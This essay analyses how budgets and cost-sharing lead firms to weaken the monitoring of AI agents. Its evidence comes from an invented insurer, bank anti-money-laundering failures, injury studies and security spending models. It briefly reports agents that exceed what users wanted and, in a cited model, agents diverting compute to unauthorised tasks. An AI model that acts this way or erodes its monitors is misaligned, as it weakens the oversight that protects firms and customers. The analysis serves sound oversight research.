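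A high price wouldn't prove much either. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied test conversations with an ordering agent that a coffee brand in Singapore uses. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic gate that was supposed to catch bad ones flagged none, though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220, the judge that scored the conversations recorded a suspected bug in 125, but the gate wasn't connected to those scores and reacted only to technical failures and a few fixed rules. Buying a better judge wouldn't have helped until someone connected the two.

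### Raising the threshold

Raising the flagging threshold saves staff time but doesn't change the cost of running the judge. In Advani's test, reducing the share of flagged cases from 10% to 5% lowered the detector's recall from 72% to 51%. Half of the flags at the 10% level were false alarms, so the reduction removed around 70% of the false alarms and about 30% of the correct flags.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar trade-off in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can use a classifier to decide which actions to block. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of actions in ordinary traffic and missed 6.6% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic added a second stage that reconsiders everything the first one flags. False alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. Adding a stage is different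 from moving a threshold, but it also trades recall for fewer interruptions.

At the insurer, that change would often be worthwhile. With a million actions a month, it would remove about 81,000 false alarms, saving $648,000 at $8 each. It would also let through about five more harmful actions, at a cost of $52,000. The insurer as a whole should refuse the change only if a missed harmful action cost more than about $125,000. A division that bears all the cost of false alarms but only a fifth of the losses would accept it until a miss cost about $623,000. If a miss costs between those two amounts, the division would erode monitoring by accepting a change that the insurer should refuse.

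The division bears the cost of false alarms even when head office pays for the judge. If they cost it an amount a per action, its gain becomes

f × p × q × L − k × c − a

Suppose head office pays for the strong judge, but false alarms cost the division $0.10 per action, as they would if 1.25% of actions triggered one at $8 each. The division's $0.08 benefit per action then becomes a $0.02 loss, so it would rather switch the judge off even though it gets the judge for free. The insurer as a whole still gains $0.20 per action after paying for both the judge and the false alarms, so switching the judge off would cost it $200,000 a month.

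The false alarms on the cost sheet were less expensive, at $36,000 a month, or $0.036 per action. A division with a free strong judge would accept them. But if the division had to pay the full price of a judge, the false alarms would turn its gain of $0.03 per action from the cheap judge into a small loss, and it would prefer no judge.

When harmful actions are rare, even an accurate judge can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that go rogue, one judge caught 95.4% of harmful cases and flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. Harmful cases made up 8.1% of the test, so about 60% of the judge's alerts were correct. At the insurer, where one action in 20,000 is harmful, the same judge would raise about 56,000 false alarms a month to catch 48 harmful actions. Handling the false alarms would cost $448,000, and the catches would save $477,000.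 If the judge itself cost more than $0.03 per action, dropping it would save more money than it lost.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some of the most direct evidence of how people respond to such costs. Without auto mode's classifier, Claude Code asks its user to approve commands one at a time. Users approve 97% of these requests, and 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and showed each one a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, and the rate dropped from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

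These users were saving their own time rather than a department's money, and Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making its classifier the default. But they had the same reason as the division to weaken the check, since they bore the burden of the interruptions and controlled the setting. At the same time, Anthropic stopped charging users on several plans for the classifier's extra tokens. The announcement includes no figures on whether the charge had discouraged anyone from using the classifier.

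### Why the loss share is often low

A loss share of 0.2 can result from several smaller reductions. Suppose half of the loss from a bad action falls on other departments or on customers. The insurer traces 80% of the rest back to the home division, and half of that arrives after the division's manager has moved to another job. The manager's share is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. The delayed losses still reach the division's budget, but the calculation excludes them because they fall on the next manager, and the current manager sets the threshold.

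The division may never pay for harm to customers. If the agent wrongly refuses a claim, the customer bears the loss first. Some customers give up, and if others complain or sue, the legal department may pay. Small errors are also hard to trace. An agent that overpays thousands of claims by $20 each could cost a lot without producing a case that anyone investigates.

The same gap can exist between firms. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which AI agents divert some of their firms' computing power to unauthorised tasks. More diversion raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, but each investor in AI takes that risk as given and bears only a small part of the harm its own agents add. In the model, diversion also makes the remaining useful work more valuable, which discourages further diversion. Diversion stays fairly low under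 Pinter's central estimates, which were obtained by asking AI models. Even so, a division that monitors as much as its own firm wants could be monitoring too little for everyone else.

Accident law offers a close parallel to the loss share. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considers a party that can spend money on care to make an accident less likely. After an accident, the victim may not sue, perhaps because the harm is spread over many people or hard to trace to its source, and an injurer that is sued can't pay more than it owns. The injurer therefore compares the cost of care with the expected payment, which can be much smaller than the expected harm, and takes too little care. It still takes some care, though, and takes more when the harm it could have to pay for is greater.

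An injurer can pay only what they own, which suggests that a manager's share of the loss could be lowest for the worst accidents. A manager can lose a bonus or a job but can't repay $10 million. If the worst personal outcome is equivalent to losing $200,000, that is 20% of a $1 million loss but only 2% of a $10 million loss. In *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability*, Shavell (1997) examines how much the law should make a corporation pay for harm when it has limited ability to penalise its employees.

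Timing makes the difference larger, because the bill for the judge arrives every month, while a regulator may take years to fine the insurer for refusing valid claims. A manager with an annual profit target has little reason to spend money this year to avoid a fine three years from now.

### Measured and unmeasured work

A manager's targets can favour cuts to monitoring even when the division will eventually bear much of the resulting loss. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of people with several tasks explains why. If the tasks compete for the same time, paying more for one draws attention away from the others. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

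Their strongest result is that when a job combines a measurable task with one that is essential but unmeasurable, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. People will do a certain amount of work without extra pay, and up to that amount they will divide their time however the employer wants. Once there is a bonus for the measurable task, every hour spent on the other one means giving up bonus pay, so in the model they stop doing the unmeasurable task completely.

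The home division's monthly report shows how many claims the agent settled and what each one cost, but it can't show the bad payments that checks prevented. If head office pays for monitoring and false alarms are rare, a manager with a bonus for low costs gains nothing by cutting checks and will probably go along with what head office wants. Under chargeback, the cost of the checks counts in the division's measured results, but their benefit still doesn't.

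Holmstrom and Milgrom point to evidence that firms weaken incentives when something important is hard to measure. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's let franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue (before other costs), while managers of company-owned outlets typically get no bonus tied to sales or profit. A franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it, whereas a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might let it decline. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm used its own sales staff or independent agents.

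None of this evidence concerns monitoring, and the result that people drop the unmeasured task completely is an extreme case. A firm can estimate a judge's recall even though it can't count every accident the judge prevented. But the theory suggests that chargeback is riskier in a division whose managers have large bonuses tied to cost or profit than in one whose managers earn a fixed salary.

### Objections to the model

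The calculation assumes that the division's manager knows the risks, cares only about the average financial result and can choose the judge, the coverage and the threshold freely. It also assumes that catching a harmful action avoids the whole loss, and that monitoring doesn't change how the agent behaves. Managers who fear one terrible month would buy more monitoring than the formula predicts, while those who underestimate the risk would buy less. If the home division's manager had to pay the full cost and believed that one action in 100,000 was harmful, rather than one in 20,000, even the cheap judge would no longer seem worth buying.

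Reputation could make the division care more about the agent's mistakes. If they reached the newspapers, top management would blame the head of the division, however the accounts divided the loss. This would raise the effective loss share, but it might not be enough. At a loss share of 0.4, twice the original figure, a division that paid the full cost would gain $0.06 per action from the strong judge and $0.07 from the cheap one, so it would still pick the cheap one. Reputation is also likely to matter more for a spectacular failure than for a steady stream of overpayments that nobody outside the company hears about.

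Professional norms are another reason to doubt that managers follow the formula. Many claims managers would refuse to weaken a check they believed protected customers, whatever it did to their budget. This is consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, which assumes that people do some work without extra pay. Norms probably help most when a decision obviously affects safety, and may help less when an engineer follows a software guide and reduces a sampling rate from 100% to 5%.

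The best argument for letting the division decide is that it knows its own risks. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists knowledge of the risk as one of four factors for choosing between liability and regulation, along with the injurer's ability to pay, the chance of escaping a lawsuit and administrative costs. In the 1983 model, a regulator that can't see individual risks has to set the same standard for everyone, so low-risk people take too much care and high-risk people take too little. A head office that required the strong judge for every agent would similarly waste money on agents that only look up policies. The home division knows that payments are more dangerous than policy lookups, and a charge for each check gives it a reason to use that knowledge.

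The same knowledge can also harm the insurer. A claims manager who knows which payments are risky may also know that wrongful refusals rarely affect the division's budget. The manager could then save money by checking payments carefully and refusals hardly at all. Shavell found that combining a minimum standard with liability usually works better than using either one alone. But if people expect to pay for only a very small part of the harm they cause, they do only what the standard requires, even with liability.

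## What tight budgets did to monitoring in banks and to safety at work

The model shows when a manager has a reason to weaken a check, but not how often real managers do so. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from banks. US law requires them to monitor customers' transactions for signs of money laundering, and they use software and human reviewers to do it, much as the insurer would. Two criminal cases revealed what happened when large American banks held down the cost of this work. Studies of workplace injuries are less detailed but cover far more firms.

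### How banks monitor transactions

A bank's monitoring software compares transactions with a set of rules, which banks call scenarios. One rule might flag a business that deposits an unusual amount of cash, and another might flag money that leaves an account soon after it arrives. When a transaction meets a rule's conditions, the software raises an alert, and an analyst decides whether the activity is suspicious. If it is, the bank has to file a suspicious activity report, generally within 30 days, with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury.

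A bank's monitoring rules do the same job as the insurer's judge, and the amounts of money written into them act as thresholds. A bank's loss share may be even lower than the home insurance division's, because a money launderer is a paying customer and the victims are usually outside the bank. The bank loses money mainly if the authorities find out and penalise it.

### U.S. Bank's cap on alerts

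U.S. Bank is the fifth-largest bank in the United States. In 2018 its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, agreed to a statement of facts with the U.S. Department of Justice about the bank's monitoring between 2009 and 2014. For much of that time the bank had only 25 to 30 people to investigate alerts. It had 32 investigators in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion.

The bank used two kinds of automated check. The first scored transactions every month by how unusual they were for the customer. On the software vendor's advice, the bank set this check to produce a fixed number of alerts, rather than an alert for every transaction above a certain level of risk. The bank then cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though it was growing. The second check was a set of 22 rules, and the bank capped the alerts from the six rules that usually produced the most.

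If the number of suspicious transactions doubles and the bank still accepts only 500 alerts, the threshold for an alert rises without anyone deciding to raise it. Bank staff wrote as early as 2005 that the limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels". The bank's official reason for cutting the first cap was that the 22 rules found suspicious activity better, so investigators should spend their time on those. That could have saved money efficiently, but the bank capped the most productive rules as well.

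Because of the caps, investigators reviewed only a small fraction of what the software flagged. They reviewed fewer than 100 of the more than 57,000 customers flagged in a June 2013 report on wire transfers, though the larger figure may count some customers twice.

From at least 2007, the bank checked what its monitoring was missing through below-threshold testing, in which investigators reviewed a sample of cases just under the alert threshold that they would normally have ignored. In one of these exercises, they had tested 47 cases by October 2009, and 17 had led to a suspicious activity report. That is 36%, although the internal memo that gave these numbers put the rate at 26%.

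In the memo, the officer in charge of preventing money laundering asked the chief compliance officer to hire more people. The bank was on course to file 47% more suspicious activity reports than two years earlier, with only 15.6% more staff. The officer got no reply and sent a similar memo in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two investigators.

Later tests gave even higher rates. In November 2011, the employee who ran them reported that across four rules, between 30% and 80% of the sampled cases had led to a report over the past year. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) gives the average as 50%. Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank didn't have enough investigators to handle the extra alerts.

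In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. U.S. Bancorp later agreed that the main reason was that they kept turning up suspicious activity that the bank lacked the resources to investigate. The employee left this out of the committee's minutes, partly because the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to see them. The reason recorded instead was that most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold anyway, although fewer than half had done so in the small analysis behind this claim.

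A new officer took over in July 2012 and ordered an end to the fixed number of alerts. The bank switched to fixed score thresholds. These looked as if they reflected risk, but the bank still set them according to its number of investigators, choosing scores that would produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly total then stayed between 380 and 610.

### What U.S. Bank had missed

After the OCC took action in 2015, the bank reviewed old transactions, mostly from six-month periods. The review produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering $719 million in transactions. According to FinCEN, limits on alerts accounted for 1,528 of the late reports. Another 431 concerned a money transfer service that the bank offered in its branches, including to people without an account. The bank's software never checked the service's transfers. The other 162 reports concerned high-risk customers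 and large cash services, and covered more than half of the money.

Only about 9% of the alerts in the look-back led to a report, compared with about half of the cases in the earlier tests. The look-back covered other kinds of activity, and it probably included cases much further below the old thresholds, where suspicious activity should be rarer. The 50% rate therefore applies to cases just under the threshold, not to everything the bank ignored. A report also records only a suspicion, which may be unfounded.

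U.S. Bancorp agreed to pay $528 million, and its bank agreed to pay FinCEN another $70 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. By then the bank had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts. Suppose it had employed 200 more investigators for five years, at $100,000 each per year. They would have cost $100 million, about a sixth of the penalties. On these assumptions, hiring them would have saved the bank money if the chance of such penalties was above one in six. The bank's main OCC examiner had repeatedly warned staff about the practice, so the chance was probably higher than that, which would make the cap erosion even if only the bank's own money counts.

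FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. That was less than a tenth of 1% of what the company and the bank agreed to pay, which fits the earlier point that managers bear only a small share of the largest losses. This comparison doesn't count any harm to LaFontaine's career.

### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain an adequate programme against it. Its executives followed what they called a "flat cost paradigm". They expected every department, including the one responsible for preventing money laundering, to keep its budget the same each year even though revenue was growing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024) reports that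 the bank's parent group spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, while the US bank's profits rose about 26%.

The largest gap was in which transactions TD's software checked. From about 2011, it did not check domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House (a network that carries wages and bill payments), most cheques, or transfers between accounts at the bank. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it left 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion unchecked. These were 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value.

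Some of these transactions were low-risk, and a bank could have good reasons not to check them all. But TD had not systematically reviewed its decision to exclude them since 2008. In 2012, the bank raised its own risk rating for domestic transfers to "medium", largely because it wasn't monitoring them. Staff proposed new rules to fill the gap, but an executive rejected them. The flat budget probably didn't create this gap, since the court documents describe that policy only from 2014, but it helps explain why the gap lasted so long.

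Some of TD's thresholds were also too high to be useful. In 2020 it added payments through Zelle, a service for sending money to other people, to two rules designed for wire transfers. The rules flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but Zelle payments were limited to $10,000 over 30 days. The U.S. Department of Justice concluded that the activity these rules could catch effectively couldn't happen through Zelle. Even so, managers told the OCC in 2021 that the bank was monitoring Zelle, and a list of monitored products would have given the same impression.

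The bank weakened its set of rules too. It added none from at least 2014 until late 2022 and removed at least nine. (FinCEN counts a dozen additions between 2013 and 2015, which may conflict slightly with this account.) In 2011, TD had switched off several rules about large cash deposits by businesses, planning to adjust and restore them, but they stayed off until late 2022. Meanwhile, a money laundering network deposited more than $122 million in cash in one account without triggering an automated alert, though one of the disabled rules would have triggered about 161.

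TD's managers knew about the U.S. Bank case. One senior executive told an internal committee that TD did a lot of work below each threshold, whereas U.S. Bank had "ignored or discontinued" its tests. But TD had effectively stopped its own tests by the start of 2018 because of limited resources and competing priorities. From then until 2022, it tested the threshold of only one of its roughly 40 rules.

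### Why TD's managers kept costs down

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) found that TD's global head of anti-money-laundering and the officer responsible for the US programme had both listed working within the flat budget as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments. TD admits the facts in the order that are also in its guilty pleas, but neither admits nor denies the rest. The managers' incentives were close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of measured and unmeasured work, since a budget is much easier to measure than undetected money laundering.

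In 2018, TD had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. When a senior executive raised concerns the next year, the global head responded in part by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". Managers later described new rules that weren't absolutely required as "regrettable spend". When they considered changes to the rules on high-risk countries, they approved only those that would not increase the number of false alarms. Adding every high-risk country to the rules on cash machine withdrawals would have increased the monthly alerts from those rules by more than 250%.

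Staffing would have been most of the cost of wider coverage. When TD prepared to switch to software that checked more transactions, it estimated it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff.

The shortage of reviewers also discouraged other employees from raising concerns. Branch staff had reported a man who was laundering hundreds of millions of dollars through TD, sometimes depositing more than $1 million in cash in a day. The team that received these reports had too few people, so in 2020 it began telling branches that they didn't need to send more about certain customers, including his network, unless the activity changed or continued beyond 60 days. Several branch employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the activity.

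Cost wasn't the only reason for TD's failures. Its executives also wanted to keep banking convenient for customers, and long delays in replacing the monitoring software led them to freeze changes to the rules. FinCEN attributes much of the delay to underinvestment, but these problems make it hard to say what would have happened if the same managers had had a bigger budget. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, TD agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties, and FinCEN imposed a separate $1.3 billion penalty.

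### The same cuts in an AI system

Most of what the two banks did has a close equivalent in AI monitoring.

| What the bank did | Bank | Equivalent in AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Left out domestic transfers and most cheques | TD Bank | Lower coverage |
| Left out money transfers by people without an account | U.S. Bank | Lower coverage |
| Blocked new alerts on accounts with an alert in the past 90 days | U.S. Bank | Lower coverage |
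| Removed rules and added no new ones for years | TD Bank | A worse judge, with lower recall |
| Put off software upgrades | Both | A worse judge |
| Limited alerts to what its investigators could handle | U.S. Bank | A higher threshold |
| Applied wire transfer limits to Zelle | TD Bank | A threshold too high to catch anything |
| Stopped nearly all or all below-threshold testing | Both | Less knowledge of what the threshold misses |

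The 90-day rule was particularly wasteful, because an account that has already triggered an alert is a sensible place to look for more. A limited 2013 review of three U.S. Bank rules estimated that the 90-day rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been productive.

Ending the tests didn't directly reduce the number of suspicious transactions that either bank caught. It saved little compared with the cost of investigating the alerts that a lower threshold would have produced. But it removed the best evidence that the thresholds were too high, which made it easier to leave them alone. An AI team could run the same kind of test on a judge, and a decision to stop would deserve attention even if it saved little.

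U.S. Bank also avoided paying for an independent check of its software. The employee who managed the system wrote the assessment himself and asked a colleague to sign it. He told the colleague that a proper outside review "would cost tens of thousands" and that the colleague would be enough until someone forced the bank to pay for one.

### Central budgets can also cause erosion

Both banks had central compliance departments, and their monitoring suffered because those departments had too little money. These cases are evidence that central funding is not enough to protect monitoring. Neither case involved a business unit that paid a chargeback, so they don't show what happens when a firm bills its business units.

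The earlier formula helps explain this. A central department with a fixed budget pays the full cost of each extra check, while a fine may come out of the parent company's funds years later. Its cost share is 1 and its loss share may be close to zero, so it has even more reason to cut than the home insurance division, which bears a fifth of the losses.

Still, a central department has one advantage over a business unit, which is that its staff were hired to find problems. Employees at both banks asked for more investigators, better rules or lower thresholds, and kept asking after managers turned them down. The record of their requests later helped the authorities, but the budgets didn't change for years.

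These two cases also don't show how common such behaviour is. They are public because the authorities discovered the failures and prosecuted them. The court documents would not include a bank that kept its budget flat and still monitored its customers well, or one that cut its monitoring and was never caught. Prosecutors also choose facts that support their charges. The documents are still strong evidence about motives, because they quote internal messages and both companies admitted the central facts.

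### Injuries at firms near their earnings targets

The only benefit of spending on workplace safety, as with spending on monitoring, is the accidents it prevents. US employers have to record injuries, so researchers can study many firms.

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) examined whether injuries are more common when managers are trying to meet stock analysts' profit forecasts. They focused on firms that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, because earlier research had found that such firms are more likely to have taken special steps to reach the target. The data cover 868 firms from 2002 to 2011 and more than 35,000 yearly records from individual workplaces, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

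About one employee in 24 had a recorded injury at the firms that just reached their targets, compared with one in 27 at the other firms. After controlling for other differences, Caskey and Ozel estimated that the injury rate was 5% to 15% higher at the firms that just reached their targets. In their 2017 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, they give a figure of roughly 12%.

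Two patterns suggest how this happened. At firms that just reached their targets, injuries were higher when output per employee rose, which may mean employees worked faster or longer. Injuries were also higher when the firm made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, a broad category that includes training and oversight. Firms don't publish their safety spending separately, so the study can't show whether they cut it.

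The link was weaker where injuries cost the firm more, which is the most useful result for the question of who pays. Among firms that just reached their targets, injury rates were 4.8% lower at workplaces in states with high premiums for workers' compensation insurance. The link was also weaker in industries with strong unions and at firms with a lot of government business, which can lose contracts over a poor safety record. The model predicts this pattern if a higher loss share makes managers more careful.

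Caskey and Ozel could not assign earnings pressure at random, so firms that barely reached their targets might differ in other ways that affect safety. The comparison group also included firms that narrowly missed, which presumably felt similar pressure. The higher injury rate may therefore reflect what firms did to reach the target more than the pressure itself.

### Injuries at firms short of money

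In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) asked whether injuries rise when a firm has less money available. They linked government injury data from 25,380 workplaces to the accounts of 2,251 parent firms between 2002 and 2009. They could compare workplaces that appeared more than once with themselves over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between workplaces, such as the type of work done.

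When a firm's debt rose by about 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries the following year were 5.6% higher relative to the average rate. Injuries serious enough to cause at least a day off work were 6.5% higher. Future debt didn't predict current injuries, so accidents are less likely to have caused the debt. But something else, such as poor management, could cause both, and Cohn and Wardlaw warn against treating this result as strong evidence of cause and effect.

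They therefore looked at three events that changed some firms' cash flow for reasons that had little to do with safety. In 2004, the US government temporarily let companies bring foreign profits home at a much lower tax rate. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 hurt firms that happened to have a lot of debt due then. Large movements in oil prices changed oil producers' income, including the money they could spend on their other workplaces.

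For each event, Cohn and Wardlaw matched affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and compared how their injury rates changed. Their estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The oil test included only 150 affected workplaces from 19 firms, so it is weak evidence on its own. But the results were broadly similar across the three events, which affected largely different firms, and this makes explanations other than cash flow less likely.

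Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a firm's value was 6.1% lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in its injury rate. Firms may have been cutting safety spending that would have paid for itself, which would be consistent with erosion. Alternatively, badly run firms may have both more injuries and lower values.

Safety specialists told the researchers that budgets were an important obstacle, and that a single workplace might cut safety spending to meet a short-term cost target. This is closer to the home division's position than either bank case, but it comes from interviews and the study didn't test it separately.

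Both studies found much smaller effects than the bank cases might suggest. The insurer's strong judge lets 10 harmful actions through each month. If tight budgets raised that number by 12%, Caskey and Ozel's estimate for injuries, about one more would get through. Switching to the cheap judge would let through 20 more. The comparison is rough. An average of 12% could include large increases at a few firms, and employers usually bear more of the cost of an injury than a bank does of money laundering. But it is a reason not to assume that every tight budget makes monitoring collapse.

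### Other kinds of pressure

Financial pressure doesn't always have the same effect on workplace safety. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety got worse after firms broke the conditions of their loans and creditors pressed them to cut costs. But *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at firms followed by more stock market analysts. Their managers were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Analysts may push managers to meet profit targets but also make accidents harder to ignore.

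More money doesn't necessarily lead to more safety either. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) used changes in world metal prices to study safety at mines in the United States. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and violations of safety rules increased substantially, even though the mine had more money to spend. This is probably because time spent on safety costs more when each hour of production is worth more. Changes that raised only a mine's cash flow reduced injuries.

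Something similar could happen at the insurer after a big storm, when thousands of customers file claims at once. The home division might have enough money to pay for the judge, but each payment put on hold would lengthen the queue and give the division's manager a stronger reason to raise the threshold.

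## What security spending shows

Computer security may be the closest parallel to AI monitoring. Firms buy software that watches for attacks, pay analysts to read the alerts, and benefit only when an attack does no damage. Economists have a standard model of how much a firm should spend on security. In one well-documented break-in, the log that revealed the intruders cost extra, and few of the victims had bought it.

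### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm that is deciding how much to spend on protecting some information, such as a customer list. Let L be the chance of an attack multiplied by the loss if the attack succeeds, and let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. The expected loss is then v × L. If the firm spends z, the chance of success falls from v to S(z, v), and the firm's expected gain is

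[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Each extra dollar spent on security lowers the risk by less than the one before. The firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar, and accept the risk that remains.

The answer depends on how quickly spending lowers the risk. Gordon and Loeb study two families of formulas, in which α and β measure how well the money works:

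S = v / (αz + 1)^β

S = v^(αz + 1)

In both families, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss, and it is often much less. With the first formula and β = 1, it never exceeds 25%.

Suppose attacks on the invented insurer's customer records would cost it an average of $400,000 a year without extra protection. With β = 1 and α = 0.00001, a value Gordon and Loeb use, the best amount to spend on it is $100,000. This halves the risk, which saves $200,000. Another $100,000 would cut the risk only from a half to a third of its original level, which would save about $67,000.

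Under the second formula, it can make sense to spend nothing on protecting information that is very easy to steal. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, spending pays only if an attack has between about a 10% and a 70% chance of success. Below that range the information is already fairly safe, and above it protection costs too much for what it achieves. Leaving something risky unprotected is therefore not always a sign of erosion.

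According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov showed that the 37% limit holds for many formulas beyond these, while Willemson and Hausken found cases where it fails. It can fail when protection can only be bought in large pieces. If the only available judge cost $300,000 a month and prevented $400,000 of a $500,000 expected loss, the insurer should buy it, even though the price is 60% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb avoid such cases by assuming that spending can rise in small steps and has no fixed costs. They also exclude catastrophic losses.

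The Gordon-Loeb model covers a single period and a single threat. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, extend it to attacks that arrive in bursts. An AI agent's mistakes could also cluster, for example if a faulty update affected thousands of claims at once.

Without monitoring, the insurer's claims agent would cause expected losses of $500,000 a month, so the 37% limit would be about $184,000. The strong judge's full cost, including reviewers and upkeep, is $156,000, which is below that limit. But if the home insurance division counted only its own fifth of the losses, its limit would be about $37,000, and it would conclude that the strong judge was far too expensive. A finance department that uses the 37% figure as a rule of thumb needs to check whose losses the calculation includes.

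### When others bear part of the loss

Gordon and Loeb count only the firm's own loss. They list conflicts of interest between senior management and the head of security among the things they left out. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a later extension in which a breach also harms people outside the firm. The level of spending that is best for everyone then depends on the combined loss, as does the 37% limit.

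Suppose the attacks on the insurer's records would also cost its customers an average of $500,000 a year. By the same formula, the best amount to spend for the insurer and its customers together is $200,000. An insurer that considers only its own $400,000 loss will still spend $100,000, half as much as it should.

The same calculation applies inside the firm. If the home division pays for all the protection but bears only a fifth of the insurer's loss, it will spend nothing, because the first dollar of protection saves the insurer $4 but saves the division only 80 cents. If the division bore half the loss, it would spend about $41,000.

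This result is harsher than the earlier one for AI monitoring, in which a division with the same loss share still bought the cheap judge because the judge prevented $20 of losses for every dollar it cost. A division with a low loss share is most likely to skip protection that prevents only somewhat more in losses than it costs.

### A log that few victims had bought

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login credentials, and used it to forge their own. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of US officials and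 outside experts that investigated major security incidents.

The State Department noticed the break-in first. It had bought a premium government licence, G5, which included a log of mailbox access called MailItemsAccessed. Its analysts had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual entries in this log. On June 16 the rule raised several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had produced false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft that day. Microsoft's investigation then identified 21 other affected organisations.

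Few of the other victims, if any, had bought the same logging. The Commerce Department learned of the break-in from Microsoft a week after State had found it. Microsoft then turned on the premium logs for Commerce, but they covered only later activity, because Microsoft had not collected the earlier data for customers without the licence. Microsoft first dated the theft of Commerce's data to June 21, but audit logs it provided later showed that the hackers had been in since June 6. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying Microsoft's account of earlier activity because of the same gap in the logs.

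The US cybersecurity agency CISA imitated the hackers' method in a test and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in the MailItemsAccessed log. Other victims could therefore have caught them in principle, but the licence alone would not have been enough. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed this very large log in detail, and that smaller ones would find it difficult. State's analysts, by contrast, had three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access.

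The review doesn't establish that price was the reason so few victims had the log, though it is the obvious explanation. The log came as part of a larger licence, and some organisations may not have realised they needed it.

The State Department's purchase helped at least 21 organisations that hadn't paid for it. The extended Gordon-Loeb model describes the reverse case, in which one firm's weak security harms others. An organisation that compares the price of a log with its own expected losses will leave out these benefits to others. Similarly, if the insurer's home division paid for a judge that found a fault in a model used across the company, the other divisions would benefit without paying.

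Commerce's experience also shows that a firm can't buy missing records after an incident. On the invented cost sheet, logs cost the insurer $2,000 a month and the strong judge costs $100,000. If the home division stopped using the judge but kept the logs, the insurer could later run a judge on the old actions and find the bad ones, although some of the money would be gone. Cutting the logs would save little and destroy the evidence needed for that review, much as stopping below-threshold tests did at the two banks.

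### What Microsoft made free

The Cyber Safety Review Board blamed the break-in mainly on Microsoft's own security failures, and noted that Microsoft lacked the logs to work out how the hackers had stolen the key. It also wrote that charging cloud customers extra for detailed security logs "should stop". It recommended that any access to a customer's business data produce a log that the customer could see for at least six months at no extra charge.

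By then Microsoft had changed its policy. In July 2023 it announced that customers with standard licences would get detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost. It also doubled the standard storage period to 180 days, according to Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*. CISA's director said the agency had worked with Microsoft on the issue for over a year, so the discussions began before the break-in.

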